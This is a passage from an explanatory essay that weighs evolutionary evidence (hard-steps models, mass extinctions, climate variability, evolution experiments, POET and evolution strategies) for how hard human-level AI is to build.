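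He attributed the delay to hard steps, transitions that would each usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet is habitable for 6 billion years and intelligence needs two such steps in order. The first takes 60 billion years on average, and the second takes 6,000 billion. In 6 billion years, the first has about a 1 in 10 chance of happening and the second, if it could start at once, about 1 in 1,000. The chance that both happen is about 1 in 10,000, and requiring the right order halves it, so intelligence evolves on about one such planet in 20,000.

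On a successful planet, each step was about as likely to happen in any given million years as in any other. The dates of the two steps are therefore like two points placed at random on a line 6 billion years long. On average, two random points divide a line into three equal parts, so the first step happens after about 2 billion years and the second after about 4 billion, leaving 2 billion. The second step was 100 times harder than the first, but on successful planets it took no longer on average. If it were another thousand times harder, only one planet in 20 million would succeed, but the average dates would stay the same.

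We therefore can't infer from the fossil record how hard a hard step was. *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively* explains why the same reasoning works for any number of steps. With n hard steps, the average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one both equal the habitable time divided by n + 1. Easy steps, by contrast, happen soon after they become possible.

The habitable time Earth has left can help us estimate the number of hard steps. If Earth can support complex life for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, the best fit is four steps. Carter originally proposed one or two because he assumed Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), uses a window of almost 6 billion years, and its steps run from the origin of life to large-brained animals.

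The estimate is rough, but it counts against a very long series of lucky accidents. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, a rule that *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) applies to the whole universe. Humans arrived when about 80% of the window had passed. If there were seven hard steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that completed them within the window would have done so that early. If there were a hundred, only one in five billion would have.

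The model also gives some idea of when the hard steps happened. Suppose there were five, and the last was human intelligence. In the model, the other four then fall at random times in the 4.4 billion years before us. There is only about a 0.5% chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million years, after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and about a 44% chance that at least one fell within the last 600 million years, since the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that there was probably at most one hard step after the split from chimpanzees.

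But even one hard step may be enough to cause trouble for engineers. Observers would appear soon after the last hard step, whatever it was, so its recent date is no evidence that it was easy. We also can't detect some kinds of dead end from the timing. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on every planet, but the first kind to appear might always take over, and only one kind in a million might be able to develop into a human-like brain. The planets where such a brain evolved would then have the same history as they would if every kind could develop into one.

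The basic model also leaves out catastrophes. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie, 2022) finds that catastrophes can make hard steps occur in clusters, so earlier estimates of the number of hard steps may be too low.

### How rare intelligence might be

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose four steps (the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and estimated how long each would take on average. Researchers usually assume instead that the steps were hard and estimate how many there were.

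For each step, they began with a wide range of possible average times, from about as long as a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years, and treated every order of magnitude as equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the steps, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a planet where all of them had happened in time. The table shows the model's probability that a planet like the Earth has a better than 1% chance, or a better than one-in-a-trillion chance, of completing the steps.

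| Steps included | Better than 1%, before using the dates | Better than 1%, after using the dates | Better than one in a trillion, after using the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

These results depend heavily on the starting range of average times. The dates are evidence against very short averages, but they can't distinguish an average of a hundred billion years from one of ten billion billion, so the longer times stay in the calculation because the starting range included them. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors acknowledge this and ask how much narrower the range would have to be to change the answer. In the three-step model, one would have to assume that no step takes more than 40 billion years on average to get even a 10% probability that planets have a better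 than one-in-ten chance of evolving intelligence. They find that assumption unreasonably restrictive, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

They also say that accepting SIA would reverse their conclusion, and that if any step evolved a second time independently, that would show it wasn't extremely rare. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

Even if they are right about intelligent life, it doesn't follow that AI is equally hard. Life, eukaryotes and sex all came before the first neurons, and an engineer doesn't have to recreate any of them. Their last step covers everything between the origin of sex and modern humans, including the origin of animals. If the improbable part was building a body from many cells, an engineer can skip that too.

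### Whether the Earth caused the delay

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there were no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them.

Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and eukaryotes probably needed at least a little. People need more than half of today's level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, so humans could have lived here for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Because photosynthesis produced the oxygen, the timing of biology and the state of the planet weren't independent, contrary to what Carter had assumed.

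Mills and his co-authors also dispute the inference that a step was improbable if it happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic machinery by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about it. The first lineage to take a step may also fill the available niche and prevent others from following.

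The economist Robin Hanson, who developed Carter's model further, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025) that the major changes are spaced roughly evenly through the Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time complex life has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern. He grants that any single step could have been delayed until conditions were right, but thinks the pattern would be a remarkable coincidence if all of them were. He also asks why we see no sign of other civilisations if none of the steps was improbable.

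The even spacing is suggestive, but it is based on a handful of uncertain dates from one planet. The model also allows large departures from even spacing, so a less regular record would have been consistent with it too.

A compromise is possible. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds periods in which the next step can't happen because the planet isn't ready. If these delays total D and the habitable time is T, the last of n steps happens on average at

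(nT + D)/(n + 1)

If T is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared after about 4.6 billion, the best fit is four steps without delays, or between two and three with 1.5 billion years of delays. Watson's candidates for these steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the origin of eukaryotes, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. He includes the last because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

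That last step matters most for AI, and oxygen explains only part of its delay. Humans appeared 400 million years after there was enough oxygen for them. Human intelligence may have needed a rare accident, a long series of small, fairly likely improvements, or mass extinctions that removed competitors. Mills and his co-authors point out that other species have, to some degree, nearly all the abilities behind human technology, including tool use, communication and passing on learned behaviour. This fits a gradual path better than a single leap, although a rare combination of common abilities could still be a hard step.

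Astronomers may be able to test part of this dispute by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. Both sides expect oxygen to be common on older Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, while Watson expects it to be very rare if hard steps exist. Finding oxygen would suggest that photosynthesis evolves easily, but it wouldn't show that brains evolve easily too.

### What luck would mean for an engineer

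Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence was hard to evolve, a programmer who wanted to repeat evolution might have to simulate vast numbers of planets. To correct the evolution anchor for this, we divide it by the fraction of planets that produce human-level intelligence. If one in a million does, Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes 10⁴⁷, which matches the largest correction that Erdil considered. If one in a trillion does, it becomes 10⁵³. Because the anchor starts with the first neurons, the fraction should include only planets where neurons have evolved. The fraction of all planets is much smaller because it also depends on the luck of evolving neurons, which the programmer doesn't need.

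The size of the correction depends on how we reason about our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not hundreds of orders of magnitude rarer. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence sets no limit on how rare intelligence could be, so the correction depends on the biological evidence.

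Dividing by the success rate can also overstate the computation needed, because a simulation can run for longer than the Sun would keep a real planet habitable. Suppose that two hard steps separate the first neurons from human intelligence, and that each takes 60 billion years on average. In 600 million years, each has about a 1% chance of happening, and both happen in order on one planet in 20,000. Simulating 20,000 planets for 600 million years each would take 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP. But the programmer could leave one simulation running until both steps had happened. That would take 120 billion simulated years on average, or 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP, a hundred times less. This works only if the steps are permanent and the simulation doesn't reach a dead end that forces the programmer to start again.

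Either figure is far beyond what is feasible, but few engineers intend to repeat evolution. They can skip some steps, such as the origin of cells, and copy the results of others. An artificial neural network starts with units loosely modelled on neurons, so engineers don't have to repeat the steps that produced neurons, however long those took. These simple units may leave out something important, but engineers can test that by building networks and seeing what they can do.

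The step from clever animals to people is harder to copy because nobody knows exactly what changed. In one of Hanson's examples, the hardest combination lock takes 100 hours on average to open by trial and error. Anyone who finds it open with its dials still in place can read off the combination in seconds, but seeing only what was behind the door wouldn't reveal it. Engineers are somewhere in between, because they can study human brains, which they don't fully understand, and train networks on human writing, which leaves out much of the thinking behind it. If human intelligence was an improbable accident, evolution's success is a poor reason to expect that engineers could find it unaided, though they might still succeed by learning from humans.

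## Mass extinctions and changing environments

The accident that people most often connect with human intelligence is the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. It wiped out all the dinosaurs except birds, and mammals later took over many of their ways of life. A sceptic can turn this history into an argument about AI:

1. Dominant species fill most of the available niches (ways of making a living) and keep newcomers out.
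2. General intelligence could evolve only after a catastrophe had removed the dominant species.
3. Nothing in AI training does the same job.
4. Therefore AI training will settle on inferior designs and never reach general intelligence.

Gould's view that dinosaurs would still be dominant without the impact only partly supports the second step. It implies that humans would not have evolved, but another lineage might have become intelligent instead. Crows, for example, are intelligent and descended from dinosaurs.

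Catastrophes could have been necessary, helpful or incidental to the evolution of human-level intelligence. If they were necessary, no lineage would have reached it without them, and engineers would need a substitute. If they only helped, intelligence would have evolved anyway, but later or on fewer planets, so engineers without a substitute might need more computation. If they were incidental, they determined only which animals became intelligent, and engineers can ignore them.

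### Mammal brains after the impact

If the disappearance of the dinosaurs directly favoured intelligence, mammals' brains should soon have grown relative to their bodies. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, tested this on fossils of placental mammals (the group that includes humans) and their relatives. They CT-scanned 34 fossils, half from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) and half from the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), and added data from earlier work, for a total of 28 Paleocene and 96 Eocene specimens according to SABC News. They then compared each animal's brain volume with what they would expect from its body mass and ancestry.

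Mammals' brains got bigger in the Paleocene, but their bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell below its level before the asteroid impact. It rose only in the Eocene, separately in several groups, including primates, rodents and carnivores. Most of that growth was in the neocortex, which combines information from the senses, and in a region that helps control eye movements.

Bertrand and her colleagues suggest that the survivors could at first succeed by growing larger, because so many niches were empty, and that bigger brains became an advantage once the niches had filled and competition had intensified. If they are right, the useful part was the competition, which engineers can create without a catastrophe, as they did when they trained AlphaStar against versions of itself. The fossils are better evidence for the order of events than for this explanation. Relative brain size is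 also a rough guide to intelligence, and researchers know almost nothing about how many neurons these animals had.

The impact could still have been necessary indirectly. Before it, these mammals ranged from the size of a shrew to that of a badger, and would have struggled to feed a human-sized brain. But the neocortex and several increases in mammals' relative brain size had already evolved while dinosaurs were still alive.

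Some dinosaurs also evolved larger brains. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) contrasts ceratosaurs, which still had small brains after about 150 million years, with coelurosaurs, the group that includes birds, whose brains became markedly larger relative to body size. Dinosaur dominance therefore didn't stop brains from growing, although nobody knows how far the trend would have gone.

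A different extinction may have removed small-brained animals directly. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out in that recent period with 291 living ones. The living species had brains 83% larger on average than extinct species of similar size, though the difference shrank to 14% once the researchers accounted for how closely the species were related. Those extinctions came too late to explain human intelligence, but they show that a catastrophe can favour larger brains without opening niches for the survivors.

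### Whether bursts of new species follow extinctions

The impact is one event, so we can't infer from it whether evolution generally needs catastrophes. Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and Budd (2020), in *Impacts of speciation and extinction measured by an evolutionary decay clock*, looked for a general pattern in 1,273,254 fossil finds from 171,231 species. They trained a machine-learning model to place species in a 16-dimensional space, close together if they lived at the same time and far apart if they never overlapped. Sudden gaps in this space mark times when the world's species changed quickly. The researchers also calculated the shares of species that appeared and disappeared in each million years.

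The most disruptive 5% of these times included the five famous mass extinctions, seven other mass extinctions, fifteen "mass radiations" in which huge numbers of new species appeared, and two events that combined extinction and radiation. The radiations mostly didn't come soon after extinctions of similar size. When the researchers matched each event with its nearest counterpart of the opposite kind, the correlation was weak (0.20) and not statistically significant. The main exception was the worst extinction, 252 million years ago, which was followed by two large radiations within about five million years.

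Hoyal Cuthill and her co-authors distinguish the claim that extinctions have often made radiations possible from the stronger claim that major radiations require them. Their results count mainly against the stronger claim. They think the largest radiations happened when organisms found new opportunities, such as living on land. Their most extreme case is the Cambrian explosion 541 million years ago, when 87% of species were new and only 12% disappeared. But this case is less clear than it looks, because many soft-bodied organisms vanished around the same time and left a poor fossil record.

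They also conclude that extinctions don't directly cause radiations, but their method could miss a slow effect. Mammals' relative brain size took about ten million years after the impact to recover and start rising, and one of the fifteen radiations was at the start of the Eocene, when that rise began. But Scientific American's report on the study notes that mammals and birds were already diversifying before the impact. Counting species also doesn't show when any of them became more intelligent.

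### Variable climates and human ancestors

Environmental changes too small to cause a mass extinction might also matter. Rick Potts, who directs the Smithsonian Institution's Human Origins Program, proposed that humans became adaptable because their environment kept changing. In an interview with Climate.gov, *Climate and human evolution* (2016), he describes this process, which he calls variability selection, as adaptation to "dramatically increased variability in the environment". An animal specialised for grassland does well until the grass disappears, but one that can change its diet and habits survives. Over many such changes, selection favours flexibility, which is a large part of general intelligence.

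The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from southern Kenya. People in the Olorgesailie basin made large stone handaxes from 1.2 million to 500,000 years ago. By 320,000 years ago they had switched to smaller and more varied tools, used pigments, and obtained obsidian from 25 to 95 kilometres away, while earlier toolmakers had carried stone no more than 5 kilometres. Around the same time, other species replaced about 85% of the local mammal species. Erosion has removed the sediments from the period in between, so Potts, Dommain and colleagues drilled a 139-metre core about 24 kilometres away. *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution* (2020) reports that fresh water, grass and tree cover at the core site varied more and more widely from about 400,000 years ago.

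The timing fits, but the evidence covers only one region and one transition. Because of a gap in the local record, the new behaviour could also have begun at any point in a span of up to 180,000 years, possibly before the swings started.

*Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (2013) connects the appearance of *Homo erectus*, between 1.9 and 1.8 million years ago, with the growth and shrinkage of East African lakes. *Homo erectus* had a brain more than 80% larger than that of *Australopithecus afarensis*, a much earlier relative of ours.

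Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, extended the hypothesis to predict that species would form and die out faster in variable periods. Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*, looked for the effect on a larger scale. They combined 31 environmental records from 17 places in and around Africa. They then estimated how often species of large plant-eating mammals had appeared and died out in eastern Africa over the past 3.75 million years, correcting for gaps in the fossil record. None of the 30 correlations they calculated was statistically significant, and the average was −0.09.

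This is weaker evidence against Potts than it might seem. The fossils could be dated only to within 250,000-year periods, which left 14 data points, too few for even a correlation of 0.5 to be statistically significant. The test also measured species turnover, which may not explain most of the growth in human brain size. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an estimate that 64–88% of the increase in brain size among human ancestors and their relatives happened within lineages rather than through some species replacing others.

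A variable climate doesn't always mean a variable local food supply, which further complicates the hypothesis. *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna vegetation and variable alkalinity* (2025) found that the mix of plants around Lake Olduvai in Tanzania stayed stable for about 40,000 years while the climate alternated between wet and dry.

Ben-Dor and Barkai, who favour a rival explanation based on shrinking prey, object more generally that a climate that swings back and forth doesn't by itself push a trait in one direction for two million years. It also affects every species in the region, so something else has to explain why only one lineage developed human intelligence. Potts could answer that our ancestors already had hands and social habits that made flexibility unusually useful. In that case, climate variability might have helped but was far from sufficient.

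### Extinctions in a simulation

Computer simulations let researchers compare evolution with and without mass extinctions, which they can't do with the actual history of life. In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) tested whether repeated extinctions increase evolvability, which they define as a lineage's capacity to produce offspring with new traits.

Their simpler model was a grid of 401 by 401 niches, each of which could hold a limited number of organisms. An organism's evolvability was the probability that its offspring would move to a neighbouring niche, and offspring inherited this probability with occasional small changes. In runs without extinctions, average evolvability rose while organisms were spreading into empty niches and stopped rising after about 2,000 generations, when the grid was full. In the other runs, an extinction every 1,000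 to 4,000 generations killed everything outside five randomly chosen niches. Average evolvability kept rising in these runs, and it rose most when extinctions were most frequent.

The extinctions were random, but they favoured lineages that had spread widely. Suppose one lineage occupies 100 of 1,000 niches and another occupies 10. If only five niches survive, the first lineage has about a 41% chance of surviving and the second about 5%. The surviving lineages then compete to fill the empty niches, which again favours those that move most readily.

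The second model evolved neural networks to control a wheeled robot in a maze and a two-legged robot that had to walk without falling. A robot's niche was the square of ground where it finished. Lehman and Miikkulainen ran each version 60 times for 5,000 generations, with extinctions every 300, 600 or 900 generations, at random intervals, or never. They measured a robot's evolvability by making 200 mutants of it and counting the different squares the mutants reached.

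Every extinction schedule led to higher average evolvability than having no extinctions. The effect on performance was less consistent. Extinctions every 600 generations produced significantly better results in both tasks, and no schedule did significantly worse than having no extinctions. The best walker came from the runs with extinctions every 300 generations and went almost twice as far as the best one from the runs without extinctions.

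These results depend on how the models were designed. In the grid model, an outsider couldn't enter a full niche even if it was better than the occupants, so evolution was bound to stagnate until the niches were emptied. The robot model didn't select for walking far or finishing the maze. Good robots emerged as a by-product of spreading into new squares, so the experiment doesn't show that extinctions would help a search that selects for a higher score. Lehman and Miikkulainen also made extinctions far more frequent and severe than real ones, and they acknowledge that the interval between extinctions may need tuning.

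In simulations, mass extinctions can help produce abilities of this kind, but they aren't necessary. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (2013), Lehman and Stanley found that evolvability rises without extinctions as long as there is room to spread. Their novelty search also reliably solved a hard maze without them.

### What a shock does to a search

A mass extinction or environmental change can help an evolutionary search by pushing a population off a low peak on the fitness landscape, or by changing the landscape so that the peak disappears. It can also remove competitors, which gives initially poor designs time to improve. But the same event can destroy a lineage that was halfway up a higher peak. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes simulated soft robots for which moving from land to water made swimming harder to evolve, while moving from water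 to land had some benefits.

Engineers have several ways to shake up a search:

| Technique | What engineers do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | Train again from new random parameters and keep the best result | Each restart throws away everything the network has learned |
| Noise | Estimate the gradient on small random batches of data, or temporarily take larger steps | Too much noise stops the network from settling on a good solution |
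| Populations | Train many networks at once and replace the worst with altered copies of the best | The networks may all become alike |
| Changing tasks | Vary the problems, or the friction and weights in a robot's simulated world | Learning new tasks can erase old ones |

Restarts work well when success is fairly common. If one run in ten finds a good solution, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a million does, all 20 will almost certainly fail. Restarting is also impractical for large language models, because a full training run costs too much to repeat even 20 times.

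Varying the training tasks is the closest equivalent to Potts's variable climate. A robot trained at only one level of friction may fall on a real floor, whereas one trained at many levels has to learn a way of walking that works at all of them. Pretraining has some of this variety from the start, since a single batch of text may include a recipe, a proof and a conversation.

Evolution can't bring back an extinct lineage, but engineers can recover a network that a change has ruined. They save copies during training, so they can go back to an earlier one and try something else.

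Gradient descent may also need fewer shocks than the picture of hills and valleys suggests. A network is stuck at a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. Suppose that at a point where the gradient is zero, the loss is equally likely to curve up or down along each independent direction. With two parameters, one in four such points is a minimum. With 100 parameters, only about one in 10³⁰ is, so almost all such points have a way down. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, because the directions aren't independent and upward curves become more common as the loss falls. But the example shows why a large network is more likely to slow down on a nearly flat stretch than to get stuck at a local minimum. A little noise is often enough to get it moving again.

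Genomes have many dimensions too, so natural selection may get stuck less often than a two-dimensional picture suggests. That weakens the case that evolution needed catastrophes to escape low peaks. It doesn't affect the argument about dominant species, which block newcomers by competing with them.

A network in training has no such rivals, but engineers' designs do. Once most researchers use one architecture, they tune their software and chips to it, and an alternative can look worse only because nobody has spent years improving it. This is probably the closest parallel in AI to mammals living among dinosaurs. But a laboratory can protect a new design with money and time while the old one is still in use.

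## Experiments with evolution in laboratories and computers

Nobody can rerun the history of life to see how often it leads to intelligence, but researchers can repeatedly evolve bacteria, small programs and neural networks, changing one condition at a time. The abilities that evolve in these experiments are far simpler than human intelligence.

### Whether complex abilities evolve repeatedly

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of nearly identical *E. coli* bacteria in flasks containing a little glucose. Almost every day since then, researchers have moved 1% of each population into fresh liquid. The bacteria grow back a hundredfold in a day, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them.

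All twelve populations came to grow much faster on glucose and evolved larger cells. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes how bacteria in one population began to use the citrate after 15 years, then took over that population and diversified. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had done the same.

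The ability to use citrate might have required just one very rare mutation, which any population could have had at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that only this population had. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages. If a single rare mutation was enough, old samples should have succeeded as often as recent ones. Citrate use evolved again in 17 of 3,212 attempts, each time from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The original citrate users had appeared at about generation 31,500. Some earlier change therefore seems to have made the ability more likely, although 17 successes is a small number to judge from.

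Biologists call this kind of dependence on earlier mutations historical contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations often evolved the same changes, even though whether a mutation was beneficial frequently depended on which ones had come before.

How rarely an ability evolves also depends on what the environment rewards. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew bacteria in conditions where using citrate was a large advantage, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants in as few as 12 to 100 generations. In Lenski's flasks, fresh glucose arrived daily, so a weak ability to use citrate gave little advantage while rivals were still getting better at using glucose. Leon and colleagues conclude that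 the population had to keep its potential for citrate use until that competition subsided. An engineer who wanted bacteria that use citrate could have selected for that ability directly and saved most of the 15 years.

Lenski also worked on Avida, a computer world in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that carry out logic functions on the numbers they receive get extra processor time, so they copy themselves faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs have only one logic instruction, and to perform EQU a program must use it at least five times, on the right data each time.

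In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs each. At the start, no program could perform any of the nine functions that would make it run faster. Harder functions increased speed more: the simplest doubled it, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
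| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

No single simpler function was essential, since EQU still evolved in some populations when the researchers stopped rewarding any one of them. They also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. It took 111 steps to reach EQU, of which 45 were beneficial when they occurred, 48 neutral and 18 harmful, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this path.

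The Avida experiments are good evidence that selection can build a complex function from simpler ones that are useful for other reasons. However, the experimenters chose the rewards and ensured there were intermediate steps. The results don't show whether nature provided similar steps from worms to people. For engineers, they favour targets that give credit for partial progress, as predicting text does.

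### Why simulated evolution stalls

Avida does not reward its programs for any function harder than EQU. An earlier simulation, Thomas Ray's Tierra, had no list of rewarded tasks, and its programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that used their neighbours' copying instructions, and then hosts evolved that resisted the parasites. After that, new kinds of program became rare. Tierra and Avida both lack open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and more complex forms.

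One likely reason is that simulated worlds offer few different ways to survive. In nature, each new species can create opportunities for others. Beetles live in trees, for example, and birds eat the beetles. In most simulations, the programmer fixes the opportunities in advance, and evolution eventually uses them up. Scale may matter too. Avida's populations had 3,600 programs, while each of Lenski's flasks holds several hundred million bacteria by the end of the day.

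Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the first limit in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer*, usually known as POET. Their program invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot while it trains neural networks to cross them:

1. Start with a nearly flat course and one network.
2. From time to time, copy a course and alter it at random, for example with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground.
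3. Keep the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing networks, and if it differs from earlier courses.
4. Train each network on its own course.
5. Regularly try the networks on each other's courses, and replace a network if a visitor does better.

POET produced courses so difficult that training a new network directly on them failed. Gradually raising the difficulty towards one chosen course didn't work on the hardest ones either. Copying networks between courses helped because a skill learned on one course was sometimes needed on another. For example, one robot had learned to cross flat ground on its knee. POET copied its network to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When the copy later returned to the flat course, it did better than the original.

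This supports the sceptic's claim that optimising directly for a target can fail where broader exploration succeeds, as novelty search also suggested. But POET is a training method that engineers designed, and within each course it optimises an ordinary score. The original version could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it eventually ran out of new obstacles worth solving. An enhanced version from 2020 could generate a much wider range of landscapes and kept going for longer, but no landscape will require a robot that can only walk to learn language.

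Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, made it part of a larger plan in *AI-GAs*, short for "AI-generating algorithms." Engineers would automate the search for network architectures, learning algorithms, and learning environments instead of designing an intelligent system piece by piece. Clune expects this to need a great deal of computation, though less than evolution used, because engineers can start from what they already know. The search for environments may be the hardest. It would need a way to describe almost any possible world and to tell which worlds are worth learning from.

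By late 2026, researchers had made progress on all three searches separately. For example, in *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write new environments as code and judge which were interesting, which greatly enlarges the range of possible tasks. But no system of this kind had grown general intelligence from a simple beginning. OMNI-EPIC also depends on a model that has already learned from human writing, so it doesn't show that open-ended evolution can work without one.

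### Training the same networks with and without gradients

Evolution strategies allow a more direct comparison with ordinary AI training, because researchers can apply both to the same network. The version that most recent work uses has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the network. To the parameters of copy i, add a list of random numbers εᵢ multiplied by a small number σ.
2. Measure each copy's score on the task.
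3. Convert the scores into relative scores Zᵢ by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Discard the copies and change the original parameters by (α/N)ΣZᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size.

The network moves towards the copies that scored above average and away from the others. The sum in the last step is a covariance between score and parameters, much like the selection term in the Price equation. In nature an average only describes the population, but here the whole next generation starts from it.

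Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) revived interest in the method with *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They used it to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. On Atari, it needed roughly three to ten times as much experience as a gradient-based method. But copies of the network could run on separate machines that exchanged only their scores, so a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores.

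Those networks had at most a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method can also train language models with billions, which most researchers had assumed would be hopeless. Using only 30 copies per step, Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models (trained them further after pretraining) on Countdown, a task in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950, because 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. For comparison, they trained the same models by gradient-based reinforcement learning with the same number of practice attempts.

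*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) later reported a separate comparison on a newer model. The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems that some of the models solved.

| Model | Experiment | Before fine-tuning | Best gradient-based result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
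| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | Hoy and colleagues | 20.5 | 74.5 | 78.6 |

Evolution strategies won every comparison on this task, but their lead was much smaller in the second experiment, at less than one point after 100 steps and four points after 300. On a set of chemistry questions, they trailed by almost seven points after 100 steps and led by less than two after 300. The large gaps in the first experiment may therefore reflect the difficulty of setting up reinforcement learning as much as its limits. Qiu and his co-authors used the same settings throughout for evolution strategies, while the gradient-based methods made little progress unless their settings were exactly right.

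Training methods that produce similar scores can also have different side effects. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or a gradient-based method. Evolution strategies moved the model's parameters about 90 times as far and altered nearly all of them, while the gradient-based method left 88% almost unchanged. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with the gradient-based method, but evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions.

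*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the sceptic's complaint that AI training searches too narrowly. The paper measures how often a model finds at least one right answer in k attempts. The choice of k can change which model looks better. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 20% chance on every problem. The first leads by 50% to 20% on a single attempt, but with ten attempts the second solves 89% and the first still solves 50%.

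Hayes and his co-authors compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies for fine-tuning models on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning made the first attempt more accurate but concentrated the model on fewer kinds of solution. On the easier problems, evolution strategies usually overtook it once the models had more than two attempts. With enough attempts, some models did worse after reinforcement learning than before it, which never happened with evolution strategies.

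The narrowing comes from this way of rewarding answers, and engineers have proposed several ways to reduce it while still using gradients. Still, the finding matters for discovery, where one success in a hundred attempts may be enough. Hayes, Qiu and several of their co-authors work at the same company laboratory, so independent tests on larger models would strengthen the evidence.

### The cost of evolving a language model from scratch

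Fine-tuning starts from a network that gradient descent has already trained. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also tried to pretrain a language model without gradients.

The researchers first had to make large populations practical. Many of a network's parameters form tables of numbers. To perturb a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the usual method needs nearly 17 million random numbers for every copy of the network. Their method, called EGGROLL, needs only 8,192, one for each row and one for each column. It fills in each entry of the table by multiplying the number for its row by the number for its column. A single perturbation can change the table only in very restricted ways, but averaging many of them removes this restriction. The copies can also share most of their calculations, which made training about a hundred times faster for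 models with billions of parameters.

They pretrained a six-layer network, tiny by current standards, to predict text one character at a time. Populations ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, and larger ones did better. The best result was a loss of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent.

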